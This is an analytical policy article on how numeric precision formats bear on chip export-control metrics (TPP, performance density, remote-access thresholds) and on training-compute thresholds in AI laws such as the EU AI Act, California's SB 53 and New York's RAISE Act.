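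| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | 3A090.b |

Category 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips. For chips in 3A090.b, the 2023 rule allowed exporters to notify BIS and wait 25 days instead of applying for a full licence. Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres are exempt from both categories if their TPP is below 4,800.

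The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of about 19. A manufacturer that cut the design into quarters would have four chips with a TPP of about 3,960 each, which is below 4,800. Their density would still be about 19, however, so they would still be in 3A090.a. Cutting the design into tenths would give chips with a TPP of about 1,580, which no category covers. Buyers would have to connect ten times as many chips, and moving data between them would take time and energy.

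Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule, shows how closely a designer can work to these limits. Its dense peak is 148 teraflop/s in FP16 and 296 in FP8, and both give a TPP of 2,368. Its die is the same size as the H100's, which gives it a performance density of 2.9. These figures are just under the limits of 2,400 and 3.2, so the chip fell outside all four rows of the table.

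The RTX 5090 D, a gaming card that Nvidia launched in China in 2025, came similarly close to 4,800. Nvidia advertised 2,375 trillion operations per second, a sparse FP4 rate. The dense rate is half that, and multiplying it by 4 gives a TPP of 4,750. The ordinary RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700. If BIS counted sparse rates, the Chinese version would have a TPP of 9,500.

TPP does not include memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can generate text. The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but about 20 percent more memory bandwidth. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. A chip could therefore need a licence even if it met every published limit on TPP and density.

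### Does the value of an operation grow with its length?

The argument for multiplying by bit length is that chipmakers then gain nothing by switching formats. The B200 performs 9,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 and 2,250 trillion in FP16. If BIS had limited only operations per second, Nvidia could have cut the chip's count by three-quarters by disabling FP4 and FP8, without slowing down anyone who trains in FP16. Disabling them would not lower the chip's TPP, which is 36,000 in both FP4 and FP16.

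Multiplying by bit length also makes TPP a sensible measure of data movement, because TPP is then roughly proportional to the number of bits that enter a chip's multipliers each second.

TPP is a poorer measure of the circuits themselves. Because a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the significand's length, a chip at the limit of 4,800 in FP64 needs nearly six times as much multiplier circuitry as one at the same limit in FP16. TPP therefore underweights FP64, and a chip designed purely for simulation could be very powerful before it reached the limit. China's LX2, the processor in LineShine, would score only 3,859 from its FP64 peak of 60.3 teraflop/s. Its INT8 rate would raise the score to 7,680, above the limit.

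This leniency may not matter much to BIS, which revised the chip limits in 2023 to cover chips useful for training AI. The supercomputer definition already deals with FP64 for whole machines.

For AI, linear weighting can be wrong in the other direction. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second in FP16 has a TPP of 4,800, while one that performs 590 trillion in FP8 has a TPP of 4,720, so only the first reaches the limit. The second chip could train a model almost twice as fast if the model trains equally well in FP8, but it may be useless if the model needs 16 bits. The value of an 8-bit operation relative to a 16-bit one depends on the model and the training method, and it has risen as developers such as DeepSeek have learned to train in shorter formats.

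No fixed weight can follow those changes. Counting every operation equally would overstate FP4 for anyone who can't train with it and bring back the incentive to remove formats. Multiplying by bit length is a workable compromise for deciding whether a chip needs a licence, especially since the leading AI chips are far above 4,800 in every short format they run at full speed. It works less well when regulators add up TPP over thousands of chips, as they have started to do.

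### From chips to data centres

In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing for advanced chips to the whole world. It gave many countries an allocation of 790 million TPP each through 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s or about 5,600 Rubin chips at a TPP of 140,000 each. A shipment's TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all its chips, according to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile.

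BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) noted that the rule was still in the regulations more than a year later, although BIS wasn't enforcing it. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

Another rule from January 2025, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), covers factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A factory may not know how fast a customer's chip will be, and the customer could lie about it. BIS therefore tells factories to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. One way to overcome the presumption is to have an approved packaging company confirm that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion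 transistors, compared with 80 billion in the H100. Transistor count is a crude substitute for TPP, but a packaging company can estimate it from the silicon's area and manufacturing process, without knowing anything about number formats.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some sales to China of Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. The rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit partly makes up for the fact that TPP does not count memory. The H200 has the same arithmetic circuits as the H100, so its TPP is about 15,800, and its memory delivers 4,800 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both limits.

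The Federal Register text of the rule also requires independent testing in the United States to verify each product's performance specifications. Export controls do not usually require a test as well as a data sheet, but the limits in this rule are still theoretical peaks.

#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Chip controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. BIS took the position in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the regulations, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A commenter on the 2022 rule warned that Chinese users could move their work to data centres in other countries, and BIS said it shared the concern.

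The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires exporters to have a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

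A total of 12 million TPP equals a dense theoretical peak of 0.75 exaflop/s in FP16, 1.5 in FP8 or 3 in FP4. The number of chips needed to exceed that total depends on which format gives each chip its highest TPP.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Their FP16 peak (exaflop/s) | Their FP8 peak (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
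| B300 | 56,000 | 215 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| Rubin, FP4 training rate | 140,000 | 86 | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| Rubin, higher FP4 rate | 200,000 | 61 | 0.24 | 1.1 |

A Chinese company that trains in FP16 could rent 333 B200s from one data centre before the rule applied, but only 214 B300s, even though the two chips are equally fast in FP16. The B300's faster FP4 circuits use up more of the allowance whether or not the customer can train with them. For Rubin, the number of chips changes by about 40 percent depending on which of Nvidia's two FP4 rates is used. The choice of rate made no difference when counting a single chip, because either one put Rubin far above the 4,800 threshold.

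The threshold also applies across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as one unit. The supercomputer definition is much narrower because it requires all the hardware to fit in a limited volume. BIS said in 2023 that this definition was not aimed at computers connected over long distances by the internet. An operator with several sites may now have to add up chips that it could have counted separately under the older definition.

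Morrison Foerster single out the threshold and the method of adding up TPP as key issues for companies to raise with BIS, which is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

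## Does number format matter for training-compute thresholds?

Export controls limit the speed of hardware and weight each operation by its bit length. Laws on AI models mostly set a threshold for training compute, the total number of operations used to train one model, and count every operation equally. Number format still affects how developers estimate that total, how much it costs to reach the threshold and, to a small extent, how capable a model is at the threshold.

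### The thresholds

| Rule | Threshold | Operations named | Guidance on precision | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | "floating point operations" | None in the Act; guidelines say to count all equally | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | "integer or floating-point operations" | None | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | "integer or floating-point operations" | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
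| US Executive Order 14110, models | 10²⁶ | "integer or floating-point operations" | None | Revoked |
| US Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ per second | "integer or floating-point operations per second" | None | Revoked |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer must then test the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

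The Act mentions only floating-point operations. On a literal reading, a developer who trained a model with INT8 multiplications could leave most of the operations out of the count. In its guidelines for developers, the European Commission (2025) says that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision". "All operations" suggests that integer operations count too, although the rest of the sentence refers only to floating point. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

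California avoided the problem by naming both kinds of operation. SB 53 also counts any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to AGORA's archived text of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

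The two state laws probably took their wording from President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It required companies to report on large computing clusters and on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 order that provides for voluntary oversight of "covered frontier models" without licensing them.

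Neither state law defines an operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some software counts a multiply-add as one operation, while chip makers count it as two. A developer using such software could report 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations for a run that others would count as 1.5 × 10²⁶.

Industry proposed ignoring precision before the Commission adopted the idea. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends counting all numerical operations equally, on the grounds that the number of operations is the main driver of capability. In February 2025, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* described the Forum's guidelines as the only ones openly available.

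### Counting from the model

For most language models, developers can estimate training compute without knowing anything about the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula does not include number format, so a developer who switched from BF16 to FP8 without changing the model or the data would report the same total.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold and well below California's. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, compares this with a detailed calculation that includes the extra work of processing long texts and gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7 percent more.

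In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as DeepSeek-V3, only the active ones count toward training compute. By this count, training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold.

### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak rate per chip × utilization

Meta's model card gives 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta trained the model in BF16, for which the H100's dense peak is 989 teraflop/s, and reported a utilization of about 40 percent. Multiplying the GPU time, peak rate and utilization gives 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations, 16 percent more than the first method gives. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so it would accept either figure.

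Choosing the wrong peak from the data sheet causes much larger errors. The next table varies only the peak, with GPU-hours and the 40 percent utilization held fixed.

| Peak rate used | Teraflop/s | Estimated training compute | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 67 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| BF16, dense (correct) | 989 | 4.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| FP8, dense | 1,979 | 8.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
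| FP8, sparse | 3,958 | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

With the FP64 peak, Llama 3.1 405B would escape all the thresholds. With the sparse FP8 peak, it would exceed all of them.

The error disappears if the utilization figure is measured against the same peak throughput used in the calculation. For DeepSeek-V3, 17 percent of the FP8 peak and 35 percent of the BF16 peak give about the same total, but multiplying the FP8 peak by 35 percent would double it.

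Erben and colleagues therefore tell developers to use the peak for the format they trained in, and to calculate each phase separately if the format changes during training. They recommend using the peak of the shortest format when GPUs run jobs in several formats at once and the jobs can't be separated. This may overestimate the total, but it makes a large run less likely to go unreported.

They also suggest combining the two methods with the harmonic mean, which leans towards the smaller number. For Llama 3.1 405B that gives a sensible 4.1 × 10²⁵. But if someone had used the FP64 peak by mistake, the result would be 5.5 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold, even though the estimate from the model was correct. When two estimates differ by a factor of ten, a regulator would do better to find out why than to average them.

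Utilization can be just as large a source of error. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 H100 GPU-hours to train. The Commission assumes 50 percent utilization of a 989 teraflop/s peak and gets 6.5 × 10²³ operations. The details match Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion parameters and trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6.6 × 10²² for that model. The two estimates fall on either side of 10²³, the level the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. Perhaps the real utilization was far below 50 percent, or much of the GPU time went to other work.

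A published model FLOP utilization isn't an independent check either, because developers calculate it from the same parameter and token counts. For an independent estimate, a regulator would need measurements from the chips and would have to subtract the repeated calculations that the Commission lets developers leave out.

Despite these problems, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation. It works for any training technique, and developers can use it without revealing a model's size or how much data they trained it on.

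### A speed threshold needs a number format

The 2023 order also covered clusters with a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10²⁰ operations per second, or 100 exaflop/s, for training AI, if the machines were in one data centre and connected by fast links. The order didn't specify a number format, so it is unclear how many chips are needed to reach the threshold.

| Chip | FP64 | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
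|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.5 million | 101,000 | 51,000 | none |
| B200 | 2.7 million | 44,000 | 22,000 | 11,000 |
| Rubin | 3.0 million | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |

The table shows how many chips it takes to reach 10²⁰ operations per second at dense peak rates, using Rubin's FP4 rate for training. The order referred to training AI, so FP64 was not a natural choice. The choice between FP16 and FP8 was less obvious, and it mattered for real clusters. Erben and colleagues report that xAI's cluster in Memphis reached 100,000 H100s in July 2024. Its peak rate would then be 98.9 exaflop/s in FP16, just below the threshold, and 198 exaflop/s in FP8, almost twice the threshold.

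The ambiguity is larger for newer chips. The FP8 and FP16 counts differ by a factor of two for the H100 and by a factor of more than four for Rubin. To revive the cluster threshold, a government would have to name a format or use the highest dense rate in any format that a chip supports for training.

### TOP500 scores and training time

El Capitan would take 64 days to reach a threshold of 10²⁵ operations at its HPL speed of 1.809 exaflop/s, and 7 days at its HPL-MxP speed of 16.7 exaflop/s. Neither figure is an estimate of training time, because training a model involves different calculations from those in the benchmarks.

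A better estimate starts from the dense FP16 peak of El Capitan's 45,000 chips, about 44 exaflop/s. Training runs typically achieve 20 to 60 percent of peak, according to Erben and colleagues, so El Capitan would need 4 to 13 days, assuming the whole machine could work on one model that efficiently. The estimate based on HPL is therefore 5 to 15 times too long. A regulator who relied on it could wrongly conclude that a machine was too slow to have trained a large model in a month.

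The HPL-MxP figure falls within this range but can't narrow it, because the benchmark is only a rough guide to training speed.

### Cheaper operations

When developers move to shorter formats, a fixed threshold becomes cheaper and faster to reach. The next table shows the GPU-hours, in millions, needed to perform 10²⁶ operations at 40 percent of each chip's dense peak.

| Chip | FP16 or BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
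|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 70 | 35 | none |
| B200 | 31 | 15 | 7.7 |
| Rubin | 17 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

In BF16, 100,000 H100s would need 29 days to reach the threshold, while the same number of Rubin chips would need 20 hours in FP4. Real gains are smaller because utilization tends to fall in faster formats. DeepSeek-V3, trained mostly in FP8, ran no faster per GPU than Llama 3.1 405B did in BF16 on chips with the same peak rates, although the two models have very different designs.

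The change to shorter formats has been gradual. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format of 272 notable models. FP16 and then BF16 each reached half of new models after about three years and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same path, it will be standard by around 2028, and 4-bit training may come next. Epoch AI also found that the first models to use a new format tend to be among the largest. Developers of the largest recent models often don't disclose their formats, so the leading companies may be further ahead than the data show.

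### Does a short operation teach a model as much?

Counting operations equally in every format makes sense if a model learns about as much from an 8-bit operation as from a 16-bit one. Erben and colleagues say that, with the same number of operations, a model trained in FP32 performs only marginally better than one trained in FP16. Evidence from shorter formats mostly supports their view down to 8 bits.

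Kumar, Ankner and colleagues tried to express the loss as a formula in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024). Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of training data. Kumar and colleagues trained more than 465 small models in different precisions and found that low precision acts roughly like a reduction in the number of parameters. For the weights alone, their formula has this form:

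effective parameters = parameters × (1 − e^(−bits ÷ γ))

The constant γ comes from fitting the formula to the experiments. If γ were 2.5, for example, a model would keep 99.8 percent of its effective parameters at 16 bits, 96 percent at 8 bits and 80 percent at 4 bits. Other numbers in the calculation have similar factors, so lowering the precision of everything reduces the effective parameter count further.

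If the cost of an operation is proportional to its length in bits, a developer can use the formula to find the best combination of model size, data and precision for a given budget. Kumar and colleagues put the best precision at about 7 or 8 bits. Below 4 bits, the model would have to grow so much to make up for the lost accuracy that the savings would disappear. Their largest models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 26 billion tokens, so applying the result to a run of 10²⁶ operations means extrapolating far beyond what they tested. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training*, studied floating-point formats specifically and estimated that 4 to 8 bits gives the best value for money.

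Larger experiments suggest that the penalty can be small. Before training DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16 on about a trillion tokens. The difference in loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, stayed below 0.25 percent. In 2025 Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in its 4-bit format NVFP4, with some sensitive layers kept in higher precision. The model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 percent for the same model trained in FP8. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this result because it sells hardware that supports 4-bit training.

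Nvidia also compared two 4-bit formats on an 8-billion-parameter model. The newer one, NVFP4, uses smaller blocks and more precise scale factors than MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 1.36 trillion tokens to reach the loss that NVFP4 reached with 1 trillion, and therefore 36 percent more training compute. By that measure, 10²⁶ operations in MXFP4 are equivalent to about 7.4 × 10²⁵ in NVFP4.

A model that reaches a threshold in a shorter format may be slightly less capable than one that reaches it in BF16. But a B200 does four times as many operations per second in FP4 as in BF16, which far outweighs even a 36 percent penalty.

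### Emulation and the raw count

When FP64 is emulated, the chip carries out more operations than the program specifies. With the Ozaki scheme, each FP64 matrix multiplication becomes at least 14 INT8 multiplications or 36 FP8 ones. Training a model with 10²⁵ emulated FP64 operations would therefore take at least 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in INT8 or 3.6 × 10²⁶ in FP8. Counting the chip's operations would put the model over California's threshold of 10²⁶, while the formula based on parameters and tokens would put it at a tenth of that threshold.

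The formula gives the more sensible answer, because the model learns nothing extra from emulation. The Commission already lets developers leave out repeated calculations that only save memory, and the extra multiplications in emulation are similar. The question is mostly theoretical for now, since FP64 has no obvious benefit for training language models. But developers could emulate FP32 the same way, so a legal definition should refer to the operations in the model's own calculation.

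### Should the law weight operations?

#### Weighting by bits

Regulators could multiply the number of training operations by their bit length, as TPP does for chips. A threshold of 10²⁶ 16-bit operations would then be equivalent to 2 × 10²⁶ operations in FP8 or 4 × 10²⁶ in FP4. This weighted count would track hardware cost more closely and stop low-precision operations from pushing more and more models over the threshold.

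Weighting operations by bits would also give developers an easy way to avoid the rules. A company planning a BF16 run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations could switch to FP8, report the equivalent of 0.75 × 10²⁶ and end up with almost the same model. The weighting would thus add a reason to use short formats in training, whereas for chips it removes a reason to disable them. The weights would also be wrong as a measure of learning. They would count an FP8 operation as half a BF16 one, although the experiments suggest it is worth nearly as much, and would treat NVFP4 and MXFP4 as equal.

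Erben and colleagues recommend equal counting but make an exception for BitNet models, whose weights of about one bit let the hardware replace most multiplications with additions. For these models they suggest reducing the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16, based on a 38-fold saving in energy. This weights operations by energy use, which conflicts with their own advice to count the operations actually performed. Replacing every multiply-add with an addition would only halve the count. With a factor of 0.16, a run that would normally count as 10²⁶ operations would count as 2.7 × 10²⁴ and fall below even the EU threshold.

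#### A reference format

Another possibility is to convert every run to a standard format such as BF16, using the chip's relative speeds in the two formats. The converted count would then depend on the hardware. A B200 is 4 times as fast in FP4 as in FP16, a B300 about 6 times and Rubin nearly 9 times at its training rate. The same FP4 run of 10²⁶ operations would count as 2.5 × 10²⁵ on B200s, 1.6 × 10²⁵ on B300s and 1.1 × 10²⁵ on Rubin chips, although the finished models would be essentially identical.

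Converting operations between formats by how much they contribute to learning would avoid this, but regulators would need reliable scaling laws for each format and training method, and would have to revise them whenever someone found a better method. A reference format makes much more sense for a cluster threshold than for a training-compute threshold, because a cluster threshold applies to hardware.

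#### Measuring cost

The definition in New York's original law, as published by the New York State Senate, required both 10²⁶ operations and a computing cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A cost test accounts for number format automatically, because operations cost less in lower-precision formats. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, 10²⁶ operations on H100s would cost $140 million in BF16 and $70 million in FP8, so only the BF16 run would meet the definition. Developers could therefore avoid the definition by training in a lower-precision format, as they could if operations were weighted by bits, and the outcome would also change with rental prices. The amended law dropped the cost test from the definition and instead applies its stricter duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

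#### Counting equally and moving the threshold

Counting all operations equally, whatever their number format, is the best of these options for models. Developers can estimate the total before they choose a format, and switching formats does not change the count. Equal counting slightly overstates the value of low-precision operations, but the error is smaller than the uncertainty in many estimates of training compute.

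Number format doesn't settle where the threshold should be. If lawmakers want to cover every model above a certain level of capability, cheaper operations are no reason to raise the threshold, because they let more companies build such models. If lawmakers want to cover only the most advanced models, they will have to raise it as operations get cheaper. Erben and colleagues favour the second aim and suggest covering the top 10 to 20 models. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, also asks for thresholds that change over time and for clearer rules for measuring them.

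The EU and California both have ways to revise their thresholds. The Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, but a copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu still gave the original figure in September 2026. California's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the law, the department is to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A threshold weighted by bits would be hard for outsiders to verify, because one training run can use several formats and they would have to know how much work was done in each.

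Which computation is counted can change the total more than number format does. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that developers now rely heavily on synthetic data and on training models to reason, which the usual count can miss. Suppose a model generates 100 samples of text and a developer uses the best 10 to train another model of the same size. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on one takes about 6, so generation takes 200 units of work and training takes 60. The Commission counts all 260 if the data are not public, while Erben and colleagues would generally count only the 60.
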